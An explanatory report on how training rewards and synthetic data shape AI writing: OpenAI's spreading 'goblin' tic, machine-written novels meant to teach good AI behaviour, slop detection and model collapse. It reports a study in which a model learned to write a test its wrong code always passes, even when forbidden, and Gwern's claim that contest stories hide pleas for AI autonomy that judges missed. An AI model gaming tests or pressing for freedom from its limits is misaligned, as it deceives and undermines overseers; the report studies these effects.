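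With the writing reward alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average and the model followed instructions less well. RLMR kept the length under control. It also beat the equal average on both writing measures for all four models tested.

The penalty may account for less of the writing gain than the table suggests. RLMR also filters out groups that offer little to learn from, and without the filter it scored 7.34, only 0.21 above the equal average. WritingBench also gave the highest score in Jia and colleagues' experiment to a model prone to gibberish, so a gain on it needs to be confirmed by readers.

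People compared responses to 200 requests. They preferred RLMR to the writing-only model for 45.5 per cent of requests and to the equal average for 33.5 per cent. The other comparisons were ties or losses for RLMR. Liao and colleagues describe both results as significant advantages. In their abstract, they claim a 72.75 per cent win rate in expert comparisons, but they don't explain in the text how they arrived at it.

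The human verdicts also measured usefulness more than literary quality. In the scoring guide that Liao and colleagues published, "content quality" meant mainly accuracy, logic, depth and relevance, and creativity appeared only in the description of the top mark. The overall score depended largely on how much editing a response needed. These criteria suit practical writing, such as a doctor's letter, better than they suit stories.

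The design works best against faults that a request explicitly rules out, such as excessive length. It works less well against overused metaphors, because few people who ask for a story specify how many it may contain. A developer could set a limit, but any number would be too low for some good stories and too high for others.

### Gaps in the rubric

A longer rubric can cover faults that a word limit can't catch, but its criteria can be exploited too. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this in medicine and science, not in creative writing. In their experiments, false credit often came from answers that met only part of a compound criterion. The judge also accepted content that was only implied or only loosely related to the criterion.

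Rubrics for fiction can be gamed in similar ways. If a criterion asks for "a distinctive voice and controlled imagery", a judge may give full credit to a story with a distinctive voice but too many similes. Splitting the criterion in two would help, because the judge would have to assess the imagery separately. It would not help with faults that no criterion mentions, and such faults may be why the medical answers became less accurate even with a strong judge.

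Another proposed remedy leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the policy can't concentrate on one of them. This should help most when a single criterion dominates. Suppose ornament changes the mark for voice by ten points between drafts, while the marks for plot and character vary by only one or two. With the full rubric, the voice mark determines almost every ranking. If each step omits half the criteria, voice has no influence in half the steps, and in those steps GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the smaller differences in plot and character full weight.

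Randomly omitting criteria would do little to stop surface gaming if the judge also gives ornate drafts higher marks for character and theme, because almost any selection of criteria would then favour ornament. This is inferred from how GRPO uses scores, not from experiments on fiction.

### Who judged each design

The table separates the results that people judged from those that rest on automated judges alone.

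| Design | Features targeted | Judged by people | Judged only by automated judges | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one of the policy's own drafts (Writing-Zero) | Length, self-praise | A related model improved with training, but had no clear lead over ordinary rewards | Writing-Zero's own quality scores | The policy still learns whatever the judge consistently prefers |
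| Reward model trained on professional edits | Clichés, redundancy, purple prose | Nine writers ranked the selected edits highest | Low scores for language models beside award-winning authors | No test in reinforcement learning, and no view of whole stories |
| Story rubric with human stories in the group (POLARIS-9B) | Stock phrases, predictability, overwrought prose | Better than its starting model and level with a larger one | Third place of 14, and the benefit of the human stories | Prose still ornate and sometimes contradictory |
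| Penalty for broken constraints (RLMR) | Excess length, ignored instructions | Preferred for 45.5 and 33.5 per cent of requests, with ties allowed | Higher writing scores on four models | No limit on ornament unless the request sets one |

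## How goblin metaphors spread through OpenAI's models and training data

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI reported that a reward meant to make ChatGPT more playful had also led its models to mention goblins. These mentions had spread to answers where the reward didn't apply and had turned up in the fine-tuning data for a later model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the main source for the case.

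The goblin metaphors appeared in ordinary chatbot replies rather than stories, but they are the kind of surface feature that training can amplify in fiction. *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (Mother Jones, 2026) includes users' examples such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins" and "Brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

### Two rises in creature words

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI says the habit may have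 started earlier.

OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates for the 175 per cent rise, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have seen a goblin mentioned. The rise could have been from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11.

Users and employees noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin".

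These percentages imply that "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others. A third of the mentions still came from responses without the personality, so other users were affected too.

The percentages also put a rough limit on the size of the problem. If every Nerdy response had contained "goblin" exactly once, and no other response had contained it more than once, the word would have appeared in 3.75 per cent of all responses. OpenAI's figures don't support the claim in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* that the tic was showing up in almost every conversation.

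Kerns (2026) reports in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* that ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" rose nearly 40-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This seems to be the rise under the Nerdy personality alone, which PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives as 3,881 per cent. If Nerdy's share of responses had stayed the same and mentions outside Nerdy had not changed, a 40-fold rise under Nerdy would have raised total mentions only about threefold.

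### What the audit compared

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the rollouts with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

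Suppose a model is asked why a program loses its settings when it restarts. In one rollout, the explanation is an outdated file, and the answer scores 7.1. In another, it is "a little goblin of a file", and the answer scores 7.4, which is 0.3 higher. Averaging such differences over a dataset shows whether the reward favoured creature words there. Comparing answers to the same task keeps creature words from appearing to be favoured only because they occur in easier tasks.

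The reward scored creature words more favourably in 76.2 per cent of datasets. That figure would be the same whether the average difference in score was a hundredth of a point or three points. The Deep Feed (2026) wrongly reports that the reward scored creature words 76.2 per cent more favourably. OpenAI has not published the size of the difference.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of datasets either. The smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 of them positive. With 21 datasets, a reward with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 about once in 75 attempts. This is weaker evidence of a preference if OpenAI checked dozens of rewards and picked out the most suspicious one. However, the same personality also produced most of the mentions of goblins in ChatGPT, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

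The audit doesn't show whether the reward responded to the word itself. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Replacing only the word "goblin" with a plainer noun and rescoring the answer would separate the two effects, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon. Training could make the word more common in either case. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, the model could still learn to use another playful word after "goblin" was penalised.

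It is also unclear what produced the reward. Mother Jones attributes it to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any. An automated judge is more likely because a large training run has so many rollouts, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it used one.

### Transfer to prompts without the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to rollouts written under the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, it tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

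In an invented example, goblin mentions might rise from 2 to 8 per cent of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent without it. Both rates quadruple, but the habit remains 40 times as common with the prompt. A habit can therefore spread everywhere and still be concentrated in one personality.

The model uses the same parameters under every prompt, so an update that makes "goblin" more probable after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more probable after others, unless the model has learned to tie the word closely to that prompt. OpenAI concludes from the tracking and the audit that the wider habit came from this kind of transfer. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been stronger evidence, because other rewards in the original run might also have favoured creature words.

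Researchers outside OpenAI have since studied when a habit trained under one system prompt also appears under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that included the word "goblin", using one system prompt for each training run, then tested the models under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under the others.

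By contrast, a habit trained under a playful-mentor prompt, which sounds much more like OpenAI's Nerdy, stayed mostly under that prompt, where its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others. Zhao and colleagues argue that habits spread further when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default assistant persona. They measured this closeness from the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Greater distance from the default correlated with narrower spread, with averages of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models.

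On this evidence, the Nerdy prompt should have contained the goblins better than it did, but these were small models learning by imitation, whereas OpenAI's transfer occurred during reinforcement learning. Earlier training also affects how far a habit spreads. After a round of goblin training with no system prompt, sycophancy that the researchers taught under other prompts spread more widely, and the gap between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. ChatGPT's models go through many rounds of training, so their habits may spread across prompts more easily.

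The same paper includes a reinforcement learning experiment on code rather than style. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to earn rewards by defining a test that its wrong solutions would always pass. It did this in 49.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade it. Rewarded habits can therefore transfer to other prompts in models not made by OpenAI.

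Zhao and colleagues prevented much of the spread by using a KL penalty to limit changes to the model's answers under its default prompt. In the goblin test on Qwen3-4B, the average rate under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed at about 60. A similar penalty might have kept Nerdy's style from spreading beyond Nerdy. In the reinforcement learning test, however, the penalty almost eliminated the trick under the training prompt too, so it might also have suppressed some of the playfulness OpenAI wanted.

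### Reuse of rollouts as fine-tuning data

The habit could also spread through text, because developers reuse rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded rollouts contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in later rollouts.
4. Developers put some of those rollouts into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
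5. The model trained on that data produces the word more readily, and its rollouts can supply the next set of examples.

Copying alone doesn't necessarily make a word more common. If 1 per cent of a model's answers mention goblins and developers pick examples at random, a model that imitates those examples accurately will also mention goblins about 1 per cent of the time. The share grows if the selection favours the word or if further reinforcement learning rewards it.

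Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers contain "goblin", and that these are twice as likely as the others to enter the next model's fine-tuning data. If each model reproduces its data exactly, the share rises to 2.0 per cent after one round, 3.9 after two and 24.4 after five. Real fine-tuning sets mix text from many sources, which would slow this growth. Even so, a modest preference can matter when developers train new models on the outputs of earlier ones.

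OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples the set contained, what share had these words or how many came from earlier models' rollouts. A large collection of prompts and answers will include some legitimate uses of "goblin", for instance in fairy tales. The search therefore supports the idea that reusing model outputs as training data carried the habit forward, but it doesn't measure how much that reuse contributed.

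GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often in ordinary use than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. Reused rollouts could explain the increase. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether it did, or how much of the increase came from each source.

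### Removing the cause and suppressing the word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed the setting in which goblins were most common but did not change the model's parameters. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them.

GPT-5.5 was already too far along in development to avoid the problem. Employees testing it in Codex immediately noticed the goblin references, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The ban appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*.

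An instruction like this hides a habit only where the prompt is in use. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, used no such instruction and plotted how often GPT models had used these words over time. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes a statement in which Arena confirmed the pattern and said it could see GPT-5.5 "run free". This is useful evidence from outside OpenAI that the habit existed, but it doesn't show what caused it.

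The same post describes a small test that found few mentions of goblins. Its author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, several questions ten times each. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the later models never did. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* treats this as evidence against a training artefact. But a model that mentions goblins in one answer in ten would still have about a one-in-three chance of never mentioning them in ten answers. The test's questions also concerned fantasy or asked for single words, while users had complained about metaphors in answers on other subjects.

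OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered the training data, so if goblin metaphors become rare in later models, either change or both could be the reason. Training four copies of a small model, one with both changes, one with neither and one with each change alone, would show how much each change contributes.

### After GPT-5.5

Sam Altman joked in April that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but it is hard to tell from the published evidence whether it does. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research, company documents and user reports up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Sol and Luna addressed stock terminology, awkward phrasing and unimportant detail with selected before-and-after examples, but gave no overall rate for such habits.

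User reports on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, concern other features of its prose. In September, a Hacker News user complained that its writing was denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. A Chinese reviewer praised the precise wording of the fiction it wrote with added writing instructions, but found that it repeated itself in a popular science piece written without them. Such reports rarely include full prompts and answers, so Wu and colleagues treat them as reasons to run tests.

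### Habits that are harder to search for

OpenAI could trace the goblin metaphors because it had a word to search for. After a researcher happened to notice the word, the company could count it in ChatGPT's answers, split rollouts by whether they contained it, and look for it in the fine-tuning data. Even so, OpenAI didn't find the cause until months after its first check.

A preference for complexity would be much harder to trace this way. Every answer is complex to some degree, so rollouts don't divide neatly into two groups. Developers could count long sentences, rare words or metaphors, but a difficult subject may need long sentences, and a good story may need unusual words. They could ask an LLM judge to identify unnecessary complexity, but a judge with the same preference would miss much of it.

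Complicated prose would also be harder to filter out than goblin metaphors. OpenAI can delete an example that calls an oven a filthy little goblin without losing much, but deleting every example with complicated prose would also remove good explanations and good fiction. If OpenAI kept them all, the next model could learn needless complexity from rollouts that a judge had rewarded for it.

Wu and colleagues suggest measuring two rates: how often a pattern occurs in responses, and how often people judge it unnecessary or inappropriate there. The first rate is easy to calculate for "goblin" and is informative by itself. Most of the useful information about complexity comes from the second rate, which requires people to read the answers in context.

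Developers could also test a reward before training on it, instead of waiting for someone to notice a habit. They could compare rollouts for the same tasks and check whether the reward favours any of a long list of words and measurable features, such as sentence length and density of metaphor. This might have flagged "goblin" before any user saw it. To detect a preference that simple counts miss, they would need controlled pairs like those for jargon, and human readers to confirm that the added complexity is needless.

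## Machine-written fiction as training data

Goblin metaphors got into OpenAI's fine-tuning data by accident, but some developers deliberately have models write whole books for other models to train on. Hyperstition AI, a small project led by Aaron Silverbook, released 5,000 machine-written novels and 40,000 machine-written stories in late 2025. Silverbook hopes they will improve how later models behave. But a model that trains on a novel learns to predict its sentences, so it could pick up the faults in the prose as well as the intended lesson.

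### Fiction meant to change behaviour

Models learn about AI partly from stories in which computers betray people, and some critics worry that models will take these stories as a guide to how an AI acts. A "hyperstition" is a fiction that helps to make itself true. *Machining Friction*, an essay by a semi-finalist in the project's later fiction contest, traces the word to Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit.

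In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that a training set of a trillion words contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70 per cent of it. That leaves 300 million words in which the AI behaves well. Generating a 100,000-word book cost him a few dollars, so he estimated that another 300 million words would cost $7,000.

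He received $5,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Siskind. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) reprints Siskind's explanation of the grant, in which he says he had helped write a sceptical post about the theory. The post ended by saying, in what he thought was a joke, that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about AI behaving well would solve the problem.

There is now some experimental support for the theory. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The experiment didn't test Silverbook's novels.

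### How the novels were made

Silverbook's novels retell existing plots with a helpful AI added. In one, Huckleberry Finn travels with an AI companion that never turns evil. Silverbook's progress report *Silicon Morality Plays* explains that models left to invent a plot produce what he calls a "homogenized and flavorless sloploaf", because they don't keep track of which questions they have opened or where the tension should rise, and don't end the story at the right point.

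Each novel therefore began with a plot skeleton. For about 2,000 of the books, Silverbook had Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT summarise well-known public-domain fiction beat by beat. The summaries were sometimes confused, so he took the next 3,000 plots from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. He added three random tropes from the website TVTropes to each book for variety. Readers of Siskind's blog sent in about 200 plots, but most didn't give the models enough guidance on the beginning, middle and end.

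The prompts contained many pages of writing advice. In a post about an earlier batch of 500 novels, Silverbook describes asking for a step-by-step plot first, giving the models his team's own fiction to imitate, and switching models partway through a book to use their different strengths. Models also edited the books for consistency. He doesn't mention using an automated judge to score the finished books and discard the worst.

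He wrote that "to a human palate, the books still kinda suck". Plot threads disappeared, the models confused characters' names, and one phrase, "the words hung between them", could appear a dozen times in a single novel. The later skeletons and voice instructions helped some models produce text that he found "nearly enjoyable to read".

Silverbook estimates that the two collections total about a billion tokens. The stories account for roughly half, which leaves about 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words, for each novel. By his estimates, the novels alone would more than double the amount of fiction about well-behaved AI. They would still be less than 0.05 per cent of a trillion-word training set.

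### Forty thousand stories about benevolent beings

The second collection tests a different idea, proposed by the alignment researchers Turner and Cloud. Developers would invent a new kind of being with no bad reputation, train a model on stories about it, and then tell the model that it is one of these beings. They would do this instead of trying to outweigh the existing stories about AI.

Silverbook first planned to represent this being with a diamond with a dot inside. A reader pointed out that some Reddit users already used the symbol in mystical posts about AI, so the stories use the string "XXF" instead. Geodesic Research, which ran the experiment, planned to replace the string with a new token the model had not been trained on, so that everything the model learned about the beings would come from the stories.

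*Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's second progress report, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each. They range from folk tales to journals, with settings such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and the Great Depression. Each story features a being, who may be an adviser, a village elder or an ordinary member of a household. Each also illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Some principles were hard to dramatise. For example, a story about not being racist seemed to need a very racist villain, which the models tended to avoid writing.

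According to Silverbook, Geodesic found "mildly positive results", but he gives no figures. The stories seemed less effective than dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. He suspects his stories are "far too repetitive for human enjoyment" but not repetitive enough for training.

If that is right, very badly written fiction may be the best text for teaching a model good behaviour. A developer who mixed a lot of it into general training data might improve a model's conduct but make its stories duller. Silverbook doesn't report whether anyone examined the trained models' prose, so the effect on their writing is unknown.

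### The Unslop contest

In 2026, Silverbook's project held a contest for machine-written fiction that people would want to read. *Machining Friction* reproduces the call for entries, which begins, "Right now AI fiction sucks." Applicants had to explain what was wrong with it and how they would fix it. The organisers cut a hundred people in the first round and more in the second. They then bought each remaining entrant a subscription to Claude or another model.

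The Unslop AI fiction contest required stories to be under 10,000 words and did not allow anyone to edit them after generation. Entrants competed to build prompt harnesses, systems of linked prompts, reference texts and revision steps that produce a story without human help. Gwern's *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* lists six finalists' stories.

"The June", which won the Hyperstition Unslop contest for AI fiction, is about a man who turns his experiences into food. On the night he receives a medal for preserving feeling, he lies down in the dark and eats "the day". *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, written by a critic who had only started reading the results, calls them "not slop" and "not especially good", and adds that much human fiction is no better. ChatGPT rated the stories very highly. The essayist Gwern thought the best entries were worth his time and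 might reward rereading after careful editing.

Readers on Hacker News were often harsher. In the thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, one reader complained that the entries were full of clichés and metaphors compared with recent stories in the magazines *Clarkesworld* and *Granta*. These readers knew that machines had written the stories, which tends to lower people's ratings. Even so, the contest suggests that many hours of work on prompts can improve machine fiction without removing the ornate style. The size of the improvement is unclear because the organisers didn't run a control in which the same models wrote stories from a one-line prompt.

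### Allegories that most judges missed

Gwern claims that a large fraction of the stories can be read as hidden allegories about being a chatbot, usually with the moral that AIs deserve more autonomy. He says that most judges didn't notice this while reading the semi-finalists.

His main example is "The Tallyman", a horror story about a creature that collects debts. The creature speaks like a clerk who has offered help ten thousand times, and it must take exactly what it is owed. At the end it seems to feel something like regret, but its rules don't allow mercy. In this reading, the creature represents a chatbot that has been trained too rigidly to act on its own moral sense.

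Other readers on Hacker News weren't convinced. One found no such message in the story and suggested that the obsession was the reader's own, just as Senator McCarthy would have found Communist allegories in half of the same stories. Another agreed that the creature resembled an AI but couldn't find the moral.

The sceptics have a point. Folklore is full of powerful servants bound by rules, such as genies and golems, and a reader looking for chatbots could find them there too. A fair test would mix the contest stories with human-written ones from the same genres and ask readers who don't know the theory what each story is about. If they mentioned AI or a constrained servant much more often for the machine-written stories, that would support Gwern's claim.

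If he is right, training on thousands of stories with the same hidden complaint could teach a model that AIs resent their limits, which is the opposite of what Silverbook wants. A single story about a regretful debt collector is harmless. An automated judge that scores stories one at a time would probably miss the pattern, and the human judges mostly missed it too, even though they read many of the stories.

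### Can people agree on what slop is?

Developers need a way to recognise slop before they can keep it out of a collection. *Machining Friction* suggests that slop consists of parts that could easily be swapped for others. The author asked ChatGPT for alternatives to "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts", a line in the story Sam Altman posted in 2025, and it offered eleven, including "a chorus of echoes" and "a congress of whispers". She thinks any of them would leave the story essentially unchanged.

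Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, took a more systematic approach. They asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop, and grouped the answers into seven faults:

- low density, meaning little content for the length;
- irrelevance to the task;
- factual errors;
- bias;
- repetitive or formulaic structure;
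- poor coherence;
- unsuitable tone, which includes unnatural phrasing, wordiness and needlessly complex vocabulary.

Nine of the experts mentioned relevance and seven mentioned repetition, but only one mentioned complex vocabulary. Complex vocabulary is therefore a small part of what they mean by slop, at least in general writing.

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, written by people or models. They first said whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages. They agreed fairly well about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64 to 80 per cent of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked.

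But the editors hardly agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Shaib and colleagues point out that kappa can look low when a label is uncommon, but a statistic less affected by this was also only 0.07 to 0.21. Still, texts with more marked passages were more likely to be called slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. The editors may have noticed much the same faults but disagreed about how many make a text slop.

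### Reasoning models and slop

The researchers gave three models the same guide they had given the copy-editors and asked the models which texts were slop. The copy-editors had labeled about a third of the texts as slop.

| Model | Texts labelled slop (%) | Labels that matched the editors' (%) | Editors' slop that the model found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 | 38 | 12 |
| o3-mini | 7 | 42 | 8 |
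| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 25 | 8 |

Random labelling would be right about a third of the time, so none of these results is much better than guessing. The models missed about nine in ten of the texts that the editors called slop, and a filter that relied on such a model would let most of the slop through.

However, the editors also agreed with one another only about as often as chance would predict, so even a perfect judge couldn't have matched all of their labels. The marked passages are a better test, because people did agree on those. GPT-5 did badly there too. The editors had marked less than a fifth of the text it marked, and giving it examples of their work made little difference. A small Qwen model (7 billion parameters) did about twice as well after fine-tuning on the editors' marks, so some of the skill can be taught.

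When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one fault at a time, it marked a fault in 80 per cent of news articles, compared with 82 per cent for the editors. Of the articles GPT-5 marked, 81 per cent had faults according to the editors, but picking articles at random would have given 82 per cent. The similar rates show only that both found faults in most articles, although the researchers take them as evidence that GPT-5 largely agrees with the editors about which articles contain faults.

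Simple measurements did slightly better. Given a slop text and an acceptable one, a statistical model based only on sentence structure identified the slop 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of these tests included fiction, in which relevance and factual accuracy matter less and style matters more.

### Finding and suppressing stock phrases

Counting is more reliable when the fault is a repeated phrase. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compares how often words and phrases occur in a model's writing and in human writing. If "the words hung between them" appears a dozen times in a model's 100,000-word novel, its rate is 120 per million words. If human novelists used it once in ten million words, the model would be using it 1,200 times as often. The human rate is invented, but *Antislop* did find patterns that were over 1,000 times as common in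 model output as in human text.

They offer two ways to remove such phrases. The first works while the model is writing. When the model completes a listed phrase, the program goes back to where the phrase began, makes its first token less probable, and lets the model continue differently. This can handle more than 8,000 phrases without harming the text. Banning individual tokens also blocks other words that contain them, and it made the output unusable at 2,000 entries.

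The second method trains the model to prefer other tokens at the points where a listed phrase began. This reduced the listed patterns by about 90 per cent, while scores for mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing stayed level or improved. Ordinary training on preference pairs removed fewer of the patterns and made the writing worse and its vocabulary narrower, probably because training on a preference pair changes the probability of every word in both texts, not only the stock phrase.

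A developer could screen a training corpus with the same counts, without relying on a judge's taste. But counts detect only patterns that repeat in the same or nearly the same words. A model could stop writing "the words hung between them" and write a different empty image each time. It could also replace one tic with another. One commenter in the Hacker News thread has the impression that "quiet" has taken the place of "delve", which has largely disappeared from chatbots' writing.

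### The dispute over model collapse

Removing stock phrases from a corpus of machine-written fiction doesn't give it the variety it lacks. Part of the problem is mode collapse, in which preference training makes a model's outputs more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives the example of chatbots that struggle to write poetry without rhyme. Model collapse is a different process, in which variety disappears because each model is trained on the output of the one before.

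Suppose one story in 1,000 has an unusual kind of ending, and a model learns this rate perfectly. If the model writes 1,000 stories, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them has that ending. In that case, a second model trained only on those stories would never learn it. Repeating this process gradually removes rare endings while common ones survive, even though no judge prefers either kind.

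In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. Quality fell with each generation. By the ninth, a passage that should have been about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the decline was much smaller.

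The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers don't throw away their human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared training each generation of models on new data alone with training it on the old and new data together. Their tests included small models trained on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old.

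The unusual ending shows why. With replacement, every generation adds a full dose of random error to its frequency, so the variance after ten generations is about ten times the variance after one. With accumulation, the first machine-written batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third and the third a quarter. The variance that each batch adds shrinks with the square of its share:

1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = 0.645.

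The total never exceeds 0.645 of the variance from a single replacement, no matter how many generations follow. The original examples also stay in the pool, so the ending can't disappear from the data.

Synthetic data can still do harm when it is added to human data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues, from simplified models, that even a small fixed share of synthetic text can eventually stop a larger training set from producing a better model. Failing to improve is a weaker harm than degenerating into lists of jackrabbits. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, identifies eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research and argues that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the human data.

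The accumulation result better reflects what developers do. But both sides mostly study unfiltered synthetic data, while a developer with thousands of machine-written novels would probably want to keep only the good ones.

### Filtering a corpus with a judge

Silverbook's two collections contain about 775 million words. One full-time reader would need nearly 26 years to read them at 250 words a minute, so in practice only an automated judge could pick out the best stories.

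Filtering with a judge is best-of-n selection applied to a whole corpus. Keeping the top tenth of a large collection raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, almost exactly as much as keeping the best of 16 drafts. In the toy model of drafts that vary in quality and ornament, selection of that strength added four times as much ornament as quality and left readers worse off. Training another model on the filtered corpus then makes the judge's preferred features the starting point for the next round.

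In a simpler example, again with invented numbers, one story in five is ornate, and ornate stories are as good as plain ones. The judge scores ornate stories one point higher on average, and scores within each style have a standard deviation of one point. A developer keeps the top-scoring tenth, trains a new model on it, has that model write another large collection, and filters again. The table gives the share of ornate stories in the training data, assuming that each model reproduces its data exactly. In the last column, half of the training data in every round is unfiltered human fiction, of which a fifth is ornate.

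| Rounds of filtering | Filtered machine text only (%) | Half human text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 55 | 38 |
| 2 | 90 | 49 |
| 3 | 99 | 53 |
| Many | 100 | 55 |

When the training data contains only machine text, plain stories almost disappear within three rounds. Keeping human text in the data prevents this, but the share of ornate stories still settles at 55 per cent, nearly three times its original level. Human text therefore preserves variety but does not remove the judge's bias.

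A check on variety after one round could also mislead. The chance that two stories picked at random differ in style rises from 32 per cent to 49 per cent after the first filter, because the two styles are then almost equally common. It drops to 3 per cent after the third.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is a mathematical study of models that retrain on outputs selected by a reward. Without fresh human data, the average reward rises towards its maximum and the differences in reward between outputs vanish. The reward in the title is human preference, but the same process would optimise ornament if the reward came from a judge that favoured it.

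*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more optimistic results for the early rounds, when a verifier with information the model lacks can prevent collapse and improve the model. In the long run, the model converges on the verifier's information, so the gains stop or reverse unless that information is accurate. The evidence comes from linear regression and small image generators.

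### Effects shown in training and effects still projected

Some of these effects have appeared in real training runs. Synthetic documents about AI changed the behaviour of models that Tice and colleagues pretrained, and small language models got worse when they were repeatedly trained on unfiltered model output in place of human data. The evidence from large commercial models is weaker, since the goblin words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data are only one possible cause of its habit of using them.

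The harms to fiction are projections. They include Silverbook's novels making later models write worse, hidden allegories affecting a model's attitudes, and a corpus filtered by a judge becoming more ornate with each round. The last is the best supported, because selection has this effect whenever a judge rewards ornament and the stories vary in it. The size of the effect would depend on the judge and on how much other text the developer mixes in.

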